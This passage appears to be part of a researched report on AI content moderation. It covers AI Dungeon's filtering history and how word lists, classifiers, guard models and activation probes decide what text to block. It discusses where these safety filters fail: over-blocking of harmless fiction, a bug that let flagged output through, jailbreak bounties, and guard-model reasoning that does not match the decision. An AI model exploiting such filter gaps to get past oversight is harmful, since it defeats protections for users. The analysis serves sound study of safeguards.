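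An anonymous commenter under Techdirt's article wrote that players were banned automatically for submitting the model's own text back to it. The comment is weak evidence for that mechanism, but Latitude itself says that it banned some players for content they didn't write.

Latitude could probably have told players' text apart from the model's. The security researcher who collected stories that April was able to remove the model's lines, so the game's data evidently recorded which lines were whose. But blocking a passage is easier than deciding who is responsible for it, and punishing players only for what they typed would have created a new gap, since a determined player can steer a model toward a forbidden scene without writing much of it.

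### How penalties multiplied the errors

When a filter can only block a sentence, the player loses only that sentence to a false positive. In April 2021, a flag in AI Dungeon could also lead to a stranger reading the player's other stories, and the first version of the system could ban the player without any human decision.

The risk of a wrong flag also grew with every action a player took. Suppose, for illustration, that the filter wrongly flagged one harmless action in 1,000. The adventures in the security researcher's sample had about 21 player actions each, so roughly 2% of harmless adventures would get a wrong flag. Someone who took 1,000 actions would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong flag. The most devoted players, who were also the most likely to pay, would face the greatest risk of punishment even if they never wrote anything forbidden. WIRED quoted a player who claimed to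 have written more than a million words with the game's help.

This calculation assumes that errors are random, but real errors would cluster around certain subjects. The filter would repeatedly flag someone writing about a mother and her children, but might never flag someone writing about submarines. Treating repeated flags as stronger evidence of guilt would therefore have made the first writer look guiltier. Wrong flags could also easily outnumber correct ones, because forbidden stories are presumably rare.

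AI Dungeon players were angriest about human review, which is the usual way to avoid punishing people wrongly. Automatic bans punished innocent players, but having a person check each case first exposed private stories. Latitude had to accept one of these harms as long as it wanted to penalise people for private writing.

### A second model for flagged requests

Latitude was free to use its own filter only briefly. By early May 2021, an OpenAI spokesperson had told WIRED that Latitude now had to use OpenAI's filtering technology, which Latitude considered too strict for an adventure game. That filter could therefore stop a story over a battle or love scene that Latitude allowed.

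Under the August 2021 agreement with OpenAI, Latitude used its own models to handle requests that triggered OpenAI's filter. According to Techdirt, Latitude warned that these requests would take longer to process.

Latitude promised "fewer incorrect flags", but rerouting did not make OpenAI's filter more accurate. If the filter wrongly flagged a sword fight before, it would still do so, but the story would now continue, slowly, on another model. OpenAI's filter now determined which model wrote the next paragraph, while Latitude's own policy determined whether the paragraph was allowed. This was a large improvement for players, and Techdirt expected it to reduce account suspensions as well.

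The arrangement depended on Latitude having models that OpenAI didn't control. In an undated update, Latitude announced a new version of its Griffin model, built by fine-tuning the freely available GPT-J. In the same update, it announced the return of publishing and search, which it had switched off by the time of the revolt.

### The Walls Approach

Latitude then stopped penalizing players for private play. It announced the new policy, the "Walls Approach", in a blog post titled "Our Shift to the Walls Approach", apparently in 2022. The policy limits what the model may write without restricting the player.

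Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* states that, in unpublished single-player stories, the only content the model may not produce is content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Reaching this limit does not lead to a penalty or human review. Latitude also encrypts stored stories, but it has to decrypt the relevant parts before a model can continue them.

The game also generates several possible replies to each action. If one fails the filter, the player can receive another and may never know anything was blocked. If every reply fails, the player sees a message with an explanation and suggested ways to continue.

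Suppose, for illustration, that the filter wrongly rejects 5% of harmless replies and the game generates three replies per turn. If the errors are independent, the filter would reject all three harmless replies only once in 8,000 turns. But the errors often won't be independent. Extra replies would help a player whose first reply happened to contain a phrase that triggered the filter, but they would help the mother much less, because her children would probably appear in all three.

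Extra replies also give forbidden text more chances to pass the filter. Suppose a story has gone so far wrong that all three replies are forbidden, and the filter misses 10% of forbidden text. With a single reply, the player sees forbidden text 10% of the time. If the game shows any of the three that passes, the chance rises to 27%. Writing more replies makes wrong flags less visible, but it doesn't make the filter any better at judging text.

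The promise of privacy has an exception when the filter stops a story. A popup then offers a button for players who think the filter made a mistake. Pressing it lets them continue, but also sends the story "anonymously" for review so that Latitude can improve the filter. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, from 2026, says that staff read players' text only with permission for support, or when players include it in feedback. Pressing the button can count as permission, and this is far better than the secret review of 2021. But a player who just wants to continue may press it without thinking about who will read the scene. Removing the player's name from a story also doesn't remove names typed into it, as the Taskup leak showed.

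### Letting players choose the threshold

The Walls Approach deals with text Latitude won't allow anyone to generate. Many players also wanted protection from text that was allowed but unpleasant. Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon* says that players sometimes ran into uncomfortable scenes with the old safe mode on, and that the company hadn't handled the problem well.

Latitude replaced safe mode with safety scores from Hive, a company that sells content classifiers. The game sends each reply to Hive for scoring. If the score fails the player's chosen threshold, the game either offers a different reply or reports a problem. Latitude compares the Safe setting to a PG film, Moderate to PG-13 and Mature to R. It says that Hive deletes the text immediately after scoring it and doesn't use it for training.

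This change is the most likely to have improved the filtering's accuracy, because a classifier can score a whole reply and so may be able to tell whether a phrase refers to a laptop or a child. However, Latitude hasn't published error rates for Hive's scores. It also doesn't say whether it uses them in the separate filter for sexual content involving minors, which it describes as "not always 100% accurate".

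Player settings also let adults work around some filtering errors. If the Safe setting removes a sword fight, an adult player can switch to Mature and try again. According to Latitude's *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings*, as of June 2026, accounts start on Safe and players must confirm that they are at least 18 to choose Mature.

Latitude says players now "rarely have issues" with its filters. It gives no figures, and it made the statement in an apology meant to win players back. The claim is believable, but players could rarely have issues even if the filter were still quite inaccurate, because spare replies hide many of its mistakes and the rest no longer put anyone's account at risk.

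### Published stories and Voyage

Latitude still moderates what players publish, and much more strictly than what they write in private. Its *Community Guidelines*, last revised in November 2025, sort published work into Everyone, Teen, Mature and Unrated. They also forbid many things that the private rules don't mention, including hate speech and sexual violence. An author who breaks the rules can lose the right to publish, and one who breaks them seriously or repeatedly can be banned from the whole platform.

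Some of the rating rules are as crude as a blocklist. Defeating a dragon is suitable for everyone, but mentioning a succubus makes a story at least Mature, and the abbreviation "NSFW" makes it Unrated. These rules will sometimes be wrong too, but a misrated story only loses some readers, and its author can ask a person to check the rating. The review doesn't invade anyone's privacy, since the author has already chosen to show the work to strangers.

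Other rules depend on context, which the April filter couldn't interpret. For example, labeling all the characters as adults doesn't make a sexual story acceptable if its setting shows that some are minors.

In April 2026 Latitude launched Voyage, a platform for role-playing games in worlds that players create. As of August, the *Voyage Community Guidelines* apply the Walls Approach to private worlds, as AI Dungeon does to private play. The rules for published worlds are stricter and ban explicit sexual content between adults, which AI Dungeon accepts under its Unrated label.

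Voyage's guidelines say that a world's rating depends on its overall tone and not on "any single concept", but also that even an indirect mention of higher-rated content automatically raises the rating. These rules conflict, so a creator whose cheerful fantasy world contains one grim rumour can't easily tell which applies.

Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) reports that Voyage uses Google's Gemini models. Even if Latitude promises not to punish players for private stories, Google could impose its own limits, as OpenAI did in 2021.

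## How do commercial filters decide which text to block?

A filter decides whether to show or block a passage of text, usually while the user waits. Companies' methods range from lists of forbidden words to language models that apply a written policy. These methods differ most in how much of the surrounding text they use. In a story, the line "She pushed the knife in up to the handle" could describe cutting a birthday cake or stabbing a person, and only the earlier lines show which.

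### Word lists and patterns

The simplest filter compares a text with a list of forbidden words. The list can also contain patterns, such as any number below 18 followed by "year-old", so that nobody has to type out every variant. The check takes very little computation. When the filter blocks a text by mistake, the developer can find the entry responsible and delete it.

A list of blocked words ignores what happens in the story. If it includes "knife", it blocks a scene where someone cuts a cake as well as a murder scene, and if it doesn't, it allows both. AI Dungeon's first filter showed the same weakness, however it was coded.

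Word lists still suit cases where the word itself is the problem. Microsoft's *Content filtering annotations* describes a profanity list and custom lists that customers can run alongside the company's trained classifiers. A children's app might use a list to block swearing, and a shop's chatbot might use one to avoid naming a rival. Microsoft also offers a check for known song lyrics, articles, recipes and public source code, where the exact wording matters more than the meaning.

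### OpenAI's filter for GPT-3

OpenAI's early filter for GPT-3 was itself a language model. It labeled text 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. *OpenAI JS content filter* (aliyeysides, 2022), a short program, shows how an app used it. The app sent the text with a separator before it and the word "Label:" after it, then asked the model for one more token, which was normally one of the three digits.

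The model also returned each label's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. A certainty has a log-probability of 0, and less likely labels have negative values further from 0. The threshold for label 2 was -0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. The app then followed these rules:

1. If the answer was 0 or 1, the app kept it.
2. If the answer was 2 and its log-probability was at least -0.355, the app kept the 2.
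3. If the answer was 2 with a lower log-probability, the app switched to 0 or 1, whichever was more probable. If the model had returned no probability for either, the 2 stayed.
4. If the answer was anything else, the app counted the text as unsafe.

If the model gave "unsafe" 60%, "sensitive" 30% and "safe" 10%, the app would treat the text as sensitive, even though "unsafe" was twice as likely. The threshold reduced false positives but increased false negatives.

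In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked why the filter had flagged a list of animals. The list began with a bee, a mouse and a duck and ended in a remark about Japanese. The filter gave it label 2 ("unsafe") with a log-probability of -0.35437, or 70.16%. This was 0.04 percentage points above the 70.12% threshold, so the label stayed in place.

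One person told the developer that the text was "good to go" because its score was above -0.355, but this reverses the rule. The code the developer quoted keeps label 2 (unsafe) when the score is above the threshold, as the last person to reply in the thread pointed out. The mistake is easy to make with negative numbers, since -0.354 is higher than -0.355 and means more confidence. An app that followed the mistaken advice would have shown users the texts the filter labelled unsafe with high confidence and blocked the ones it labelled unsafe with low confidence.

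Nobody in the thread explained why animals had scored so high. Some of the names, such as "pig" and "cockroach", are also insults, which may explain the scores. The filter returned a single label without a reason, so the developer couldn't tell whether it had detected sex, hatred or something else.

### A classifier with eight scores

OpenAI's next filter scored each kind of forbidden content separately. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how they built it. They began with a taxonomy that defined five categories of undesired text: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment.

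The taxonomy divides three of these categories into grades of severity. Sexual content ranges from medical and educational text, which is permitted, through erotica and depictions of illegal acts, to anything sexual involving minors. Hateful content ranges from neutral mentions of a group to calls for violence against it, and violence ranges from neutral depictions to extremely graphic ones. The classifier gave eight scores, one for each main category and one for the worst grade in each of the three graded categories.

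The taxonomy counts "I will kill you" as violence, though Markov and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. The classifier could therefore detect a threat, but a developer still had to decide whether to allow it in a story.

#### Finding rare examples

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, but forbidden text is rare in ordinary use. In OpenAI's sample of user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% were hateful and threatening. At that rate, someone would need to read almost 600,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 that were hateful and threatening.

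OpenAI used the classifier to choose which texts people would label, a method known as active learning. The current version scored a large random batch of real traffic, with personal details masked. The researchers then picked some texts at random, some with high scores in a forbidden category, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier's predictions were least certain. After people labelled these texts, the team trained a new version and repeated the process.

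Markov and colleagues compared a classifier trained on traffic selected by active learning with one trained on randomly chosen traffic. Both started with 6,000 labelled public texts and gained about 2,000 more in each of three rounds, drawn from a pool of 500,000. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The classifier trained with active learning improved more in every category.

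The method works best for finding more of the kinds of forbidden text that the classifier already partly detects. If the classifier gives a new kind of forbidden text a score near zero, people will probably notice it only in the randomly chosen part of the sample.

For rare subjects such as self-harm, the team had GPT-3 write the first examples. A template specified details such as the narrator, the type of text and the spelling quality, and people labelled the results. Adding a lot of machine-written text that people had not checked in this way made the classifier worse.

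#### Labels and identity bias

To check each labeller's work, auditors reviewed ten texts per category that the labeller had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had rated above 50%. Overall accuracy was a poor measure because about 97% of randomly chosen texts were safe, so a labeller who marked everything safe would still have been about 97% accurate.

The team also split the training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half. They treated a label as suspect if the score contradicted it, and checked a sample of the suspect labels. If more than 30% of the sample was wrong, people relabelled all the suspect texts.

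Even with correct labels, a classifier could learn to flag text just because it names a group. An early version of one classifier confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Skewed training data can cause this error. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were undesired, so a classifier could learn to treat the phrase itself as undesired.

The researchers countered this with sentences built from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was an example of hate if the subject was a group of people, and a safe example if it was an object such as a "black blanket". The classifier then had to learn that neither the insult nor the group's name was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

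Adding 69,000 of these sentences raised the classifier's area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure reaches 1 when a classifier scores every forbidden text above every permitted one. The increase shows better detection of hate in general, but it doesn't show that bias fell. Markov and colleagues say that some bias remained, with the word "gay" tending to raise the hate score and "her" the sexual score.

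Adding 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's customers helped far more, raising the result for hate to 0.843 and the result for self-harm from 0.086 to 0.621. This gives even a provider with plenty of public text a strong reason to want its users' private writing.

#### What the classifier learned

In one test, the researchers took texts with high scores and deleted words until the score fell below 0.8. On average, this shortened the texts from 722 characters to 16. In about 97% of cases, the remaining text appeared to be unsafe language, so the classifier had usually responded to something relevant. But 16 characters is only two or three words, and a filter that gives high scores based on so little text may still wrongly flag a murder mystery.

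OpenAI compared its classifier with Perspective, Jigsaw's tool for scoring online comments. On OpenAI's test set, the classifier scored 0.97 for sexual content and 0.74 for violence, while Perspective scored 0.87 and 0.52. On Jigsaw's own comments, Perspective scored higher in four of five categories. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on two outside collections of hate speech. Between the two companies' own datasets, each tool did best on text that its maker had defined and labelled, so a developer can't assume that the higher-scoring tool will suit a different policy. Only about 5% of the OpenAI classifier's training examples were in languages other than English.

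### The people who label the text

OpenAI hired its labellers through outside firms. According to Markov and colleagues, counsellors vetted the labellers and warned them about the material before they agreed to the work. The labellers had access to mental health support through the firms and could stop at any time. This is OpenAI's own account, and its passage on labellers' welfare doesn't mention pay, hours or how much disturbing text one person had to read.

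Active learning makes this exposure worse, even though it reduces the total amount of reading. A labeller would see about 70 undesired texts among 2,000 chosen at random, but about 800 among 2,000 chosen by the classifier.

The paper also says OpenAI obtained consent from all customers whose data it used to train these classifiers. In its account of the Taskup leak, Latitude says OpenAI shared players' stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. OpenAI may have changed its practice after 2021, or it may have counted acceptance of its terms as consent. In either case, OpenAI's customer was Latitude, and a developer's consent doesn't mean that its players consented.

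People still label training data for moderation filters. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) says that the training data for its current classifier combines real text with identifying details removed, active learning, expert labels and machine-written examples.

### Categories and severity levels today

OpenAI now offers developers 13 scores in six groups:

- harassment, and harassment with threats;
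- hate, and hate with threats;
- advice on illegal acts, and the same involving violence or weapons;
- self-harm, with separate scores for a person's stated intent and for instructions;
- sexual content, and sexual content involving anyone under 18;
- violence, and graphic violence.

OpenAI's definition of violence covers anything that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", with no exception for fiction. In OpenAI's example, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The score is correct because the still shows violence, but it would be a poor reason to block the film. OpenAI leaves the decision about whether to block to the developer.

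Microsoft builds more of that judgement into its classifiers, which rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm separately on four severity levels. The definitions for two of these categories are roughly as follows.

| Severity | Violence | Sexual content | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Violent terms in news, history or medicine | Medical or educational text, mentions of romance | Allowed |
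| Low | Violent scenes in fiction that don't glorify violence | Sex scenes in fiction that aren't extremely graphic | Allowed |
| Medium | Graphic depictions of medium intensity | Explicit descriptions of arousal and activity | Blocked |
| High | Terrorist propaganda, plans for attacks | Detailed sexual acts, sexual violence, anything sexual involving minors | Blocked |

The last column comes from a comment in Microsoft's sample code, which says the filter blocks text of medium or high severity and allows text of low severity. Customers can change the setting for each category, separately for what users type and what the model writes.

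These levels handle fiction better than a violence score alone, but their definitions are sometimes inconsistent. They list history among the safe contexts for violent terms, yet put historical references to the Holocaust at medium severity even when the text doesn't endorse it. A classifier trained on the medium definition could block a history lesson at the usual setting. For hate, the low level includes text that defends a group or describes it positively, so a customer who chooses the strictest setting may block that text too.

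Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers in eight languages. It says that they can work in many others but that the quality may vary.

### Guard models that read a policy

As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a trained classifier infers the policy it enforces from what the texts marked unsafe have in common, without being given the policy itself. If the company changes its rules, it needs new examples and has to retrain the classifier. A guard model avoids this by receiving the rules along with the text.

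#### Llama Guard

Meta released an early guard model, Llama Guard, in December 2023 (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). It is a general language model with seven billion parameters that was further trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Its prompt contains the task, a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, the conversation, and instructions for the answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the text is unsafe, the numbers of the categories it falls under. A developer who wants a score can use the probability of the first word, much as apps did with OpenAI's filter for GPT-3.

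Llama Guard classifies the user's messages and the model's replies separately. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question as safe and the answer as criminal planning. A filter that gave the whole conversation one label would attribute the chatbot's suggestion to the user. AI Dungeon sometimes penalized users for text the model had written.

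Meta's team labelled 13,997 prompts and replies and used three quarters of them for training. Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the category that an example violated from the model's list and changed the correct answer to "safe". This was meant to teach the model to call a text unsafe only if the current list forbids it. Some subjects had very few examples, with only 89 prompts about suicide and self-harm, so the model had to rely more on its general knowledge of language.

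#### Reasoning about the rules

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could give it a policy on posts about cheating without first collecting thousands of such posts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write these policies. In March 2026 the company added ready-made rules for protecting teenagers, announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

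A horror app's policy might permit violence between characters and forbid instructions for hurting real people. A guard model could apply that policy to the line about the knife if the app sends enough of the story with it.

A model can misapply a policy even when given its text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once. The larger model got every judgement right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. Because one error fails the whole text, a model can score low on this test while judging most policies correctly. If it judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time.

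OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, the company's guard model. Running the guard model on all text is also slow and takes a lot of computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI's internal version examines only text that a small, fast classifier has picked out. Even so, this kind of reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of all computing in some of the company's recent launches.

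The written reasons may be unreliable, which limits their use to anyone who wants to challenge a decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. *ConsisGuard* (2026) cites studies in which a model's stated reasons had little connection with its decision. A plausible explanation for a block is therefore weak evidence that the guard model applied the company's rule.

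#### Faster guard models

Much of the work published in 2026 tries to keep the flexibility and reduce the delay. *LPG* (2026) found guard models that write out their reasoning to be more than ten times slower, too slow for real-time moderation. It compresses the reasoning into internal steps that the model never writes down.

*SingGuard* (2026) lets developers choose how quickly the model reaches a verdict. In fast mode it gives only a verdict and a category, and in slow mode it goes through the policy rule by rule. In hybrid mode it gives a quick verdict and continues reasoning only if its confidence is low. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) keeps a fixed list of categories but lets developers rewrite the criteria for them in ordinary language.

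The system in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) decides whether to block a text without writing out any reasoning, and reconstructs an explanation if someone asks for one. This saves time on texts that nobody questions. But a user who appeals a block would receive an explanation produced after the decision rather than a record of how the system made it.

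Guard models also have a limit on how much text they can process. *RePolicy* (2026) tested Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words of English, and another guard model with a limit of 32,768 tokens. A guard model may therefore never receive the first chapter of a long story, even if that chapter establishes that the characters are actors rehearsing a murder.

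### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

An app that streams its replies has to check them before they are complete. Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), do this by updating their score for the reply after every token. They are designed mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

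The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of text. In the chemistry example, explanations of high-school chemistry are permitted and text about acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model uses the list to write requests and replies of both kinds, and software then translates and paraphrases them to add variety. Anthropic trains one classifier on the requests and another on the replies. It adds harmless text from contractors and, according to the paper, uses none of its customers' conversations. The method therefore needs much less private text than OpenAI's did.

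#### How the score works

After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability *p* that the complete reply will be harmful. During training, the correct answer *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty at each token is -log *p* if *y* is 1 and -log(1 - *p*) if *y* is 0. Training reduces the sum of these penalties, together with a second term that keeps the classifier good at predicting text.

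Sharma and colleagues trained a filter that scores a reply at each token and stops it as soon as the score passes a threshold. The stop can't be reversed, so one high score matters more than the lower scores after it. During training, they therefore gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far.

A filter also depends on the software around its classifier. During a public test, an error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

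#### Cost and added blocks

An early version of the filter blocked about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would have made the product useless. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless subjects, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller models as classifiers. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, this version increased the share of blocked or refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

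That version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader rules on weapons, the rate of wrongly blocked traffic was about 1.74%. A filter can look more precise under a narrow policy than under a broad one, even if the technique is the same.

The 2025 output classifier read only the reply. Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads the reply together with the request. In the story about the knife, the new classifier would read the user's request for a birthday scene as well as the single line. When Anthropic paid people to look for ways past the filters, they found serious weaknesses about half as often in the new version, though this comparison rests on only 13 cases for the old system and two for the new one. The new classifier also cost 50% more to run.

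Anthropic reduced the compute needed for filtering by having a smaller classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Many false positives from the smaller classifier are acceptable because the exchanges it flags get a second check instead of being blocked immediately. The smaller classifier used a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but it accounted for about 77% of the total because it checked everything. To save much more, Anthropic needed a first check that used almost no compute.

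### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the text. It multiplies each one by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The probe requires very little extra computation because the model has already processed the language.

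Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about eight billion operations, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe trained to judge unfinished replies can misjudge harmless text. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns dangerous. If training treats every token equally, the shared paragraph counts as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to score it at about 50%.

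Anthropic solves this by giving each token a weight proportional to *e^z*, where *z* is the probe's raw score before conversion to a probability. If an early token has a raw score of -2 and a later one has +2, the later one gets about 98% of the weight. The probe can then give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In training, Anthropic also averages the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word can't easily stop a reply by itself, as it can with a word list.

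In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the separate classifiers make somewhat different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone on a collection of past attempts to get around the filters. The probe by itself flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

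Throughout December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which runs a filter alongside the product without affecting users. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or one request in 2,000. The paper contrasts this with the 0.38% from 2025, but the two figures come from different models, rules and samples. In the paper's table, which allows a fairer comparison, the older design flagged 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs flagged 0.038% and 0.036%, slightly less than the final one. Any drop in false positives is therefore modest, especially as the figures include requests that really were forbidden.

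The saving in computing is much clearer, as the final system uses 3.5% of what the older filters needed. If those filters added about as much to the model's computing as the 23.7% measured in 2025, the final system would add less than 1%.

Filters that use little computation can still block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's filters sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, because it is an upper limit, a session can include many requests, and these filters covered more subjects. The filters also had a deliberate safety margin, and a better design can't offset a decision to block more.

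Google uses probes as well. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that existing designs trained on short texts worked poorly on long ones. New designs helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training examples to cope with other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy with little computation. The tests concerned help with cyberattacks, so they don't show how well a probe would separate permitted fiction from forbidden fiction.

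### Speed, cost and changing the rules

| Method | What it reads | Speed and cost | How to change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Characters in the text | Almost instant and free | Edit the list |
| Classifier with categories | The text the app sends | Fast and cheap | Move a threshold, or label new examples and retrain |
| Guard model that reasons | The policy and as much of the conversation as fits | Slow and expensive | Rewrite the policy |
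| Token-by-token classifier | The reply so far, with the request in newer versions | Fast enough for streaming, at 23.7% extra cost in 2025 | Rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain |
| Activation probe | The model's internal numbers | Almost no extra cost | Retrain, and repeat for each new model |

Guard models are easier to change than any other filter except word lists, but a quick change can have unexpected effects. Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite the biology rules for Fable 5, consult experts, retrain the classifier and check that it still caught dangerous requests. A developer with a guard model could rewrite a policy in an afternoon without retraining, but would still need labelled examples, including rare and unpleasant ones, to find out what the new wording blocks.

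OpenAI and Anthropic each run a fast check before a slow one because no single method is both fast and thorough. This works only if the fast check flags text broadly, since any forbidden passage it misses never reaches the better classifier.

Developers have fewer options than providers. A company that rents a model through a provider's service normally receives only the finished text, not the model's activations, so it can't build a probe. It could build one if it ran a freely available model itself, as Latitude did with GPT-J. Otherwise it has to pay for a separate classifier or rely on the provider's filter.

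## What do products do with text that a filter flags?

A flag is a score or a label, and the developer decides what to do with it. Two apps can therefore run the same filter and handle the same paragraph differently. OpenAI tells developers to use its moderation scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

Moderation can also differ between one provider's products. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found systematic differences in moderation between chatbots' websites and the developer APIs for what is ostensibly the same model.

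The responses range from a silent record to a call to the police, and many products combine several of them.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Hold the text back | Azure OpenAI, when the app waits for the whole reply |
| Stop mid-sentence | Claude, when a filter intervenes during streaming |
| Withdraw text already shown | DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi |
| Offer another candidate | AI Dungeon, which shows a reply that passes |
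| Pass the request to another model | Claude Fable 5, which hands over to an Opus model |
| Warn but leave the text | Baidu's chatbot, which suggests a change of subject |
| Log the score | Apps that keep OpenAI's scores as an audit trail |
| Send the conversation to a person | ChatGPT, for signs of planned violence |
| Suspend the account | ChatGPT, for requests that sexualise children |
| Report to the authorities | OpenAI, for threats it considers serious enough |

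### Leaving the decision to the developer

OpenAI's scores don't stop the model from writing. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply apparently from the company recommends a separate check for developers who want to screen a request before the model responds. Apps also have to handle cases where scoring fails and OpenAI returns an error instead of the scores. An app that treats a missing score as a pass will show unchecked text.

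The scores help a developer protect users, but one developer in the thread complained that OpenAI could still ban a company's account over what its users typed, including on subjects the scores don't cover, such as biology. Another advised keeping a log that links each score to a user and a request, without storing the message itself. After a ban, the developer could at least show that the text had passed the check.

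### Checking text while the user reads it

By default, Azure OpenAI collects streamed text into chunks and releases each chunk only after it passes the filter. This keeps blocked text from readers but makes them wait for each chunk. Vercel's *Azure OpenAI Slow To Stream*, a help page for web developers, describes the result as "slow and in big chunks". Some developers fixed this by switching to Microsoft's asynchronous filter mode.

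In asynchronous mode, the service sends each word immediately and the filter checks the text shortly afterwards. Microsoft's *Content filtering* guarantees a warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 170 English words.

Suppose a model writes 100 characters a second. With a buffer of 500 characters, the reader waits five seconds and then gets a whole paragraph. With the asynchronous filter, the first word appears immediately, but the reader may see ten seconds' worth of forbidden text before the stream stops.

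Microsoft illustrates this with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The first words go out one at a time. Then the filter for known texts reports a match somewhere in a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters and ends the reply, but the app may have already displayed all of that text.

Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a newer guide, describes the brief appearance of forbidden text as "working as designed" and advises developers to have their apps erase it when the warning arrives. Microsoft once limited the asynchronous mode to approved customers but now offers it to all customers. It recommends buffering, the default, for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes the same choice on Bedrock, Amazon's service for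 renting models, where buffering is also the default.

The advice about creative writing makes sense if briefly seeing flagged text does little harm, as with an overly gory line in a novel. But writers are also the users most likely to mind losing a paragraph. Erasing flagged text is a weak defence against dangerous instructions, since the user may already have read or copied them.

### Withdrawing a whole reply

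In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that AI Studio, the company's site for trying out its Gemini models, had begun removing flagged replies completely around March 11, 2026. Before then, they wrote, the filter had stopped the model but left the unfinished text on the screen.

One user said that a scene with a baby eating ice cream had triggered a wipe. Another, who used the site to analyse long articles and subtitles, waited for a long reply and was left with nothing. A third pointed out that writers could previously edit the unfinished text and continue from there, but now the model had to start again, which used more computing and more of the user's quota. One user asked Google to add a way to save the partial reply.

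One response in the thread seems to come from Google. Its author hadn't seen the change and asked for a recording. The response also said that AI Studio was for testing models quickly and wasn't generally a creative writing platform, and that the filter seemed to be "working as intended". Users posted examples and were still asking for an explanation on the 24th day.

The accounts agree closely enough to make the wipes credible. They don't show how often wipes happened or whether Google had changed the filter deliberately.

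Researchers have measured withdrawal more systematically in China, where providers filter replies to comply with state rules. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots in March 2025. They wrote 80 politically sensitive questions, translated each into simplified and traditional Chinese, and put all three versions to each chatbot five times, for a total of 1,200 attempts per chatbot. They recorded both what appeared on the screen and what the company's servers sent.

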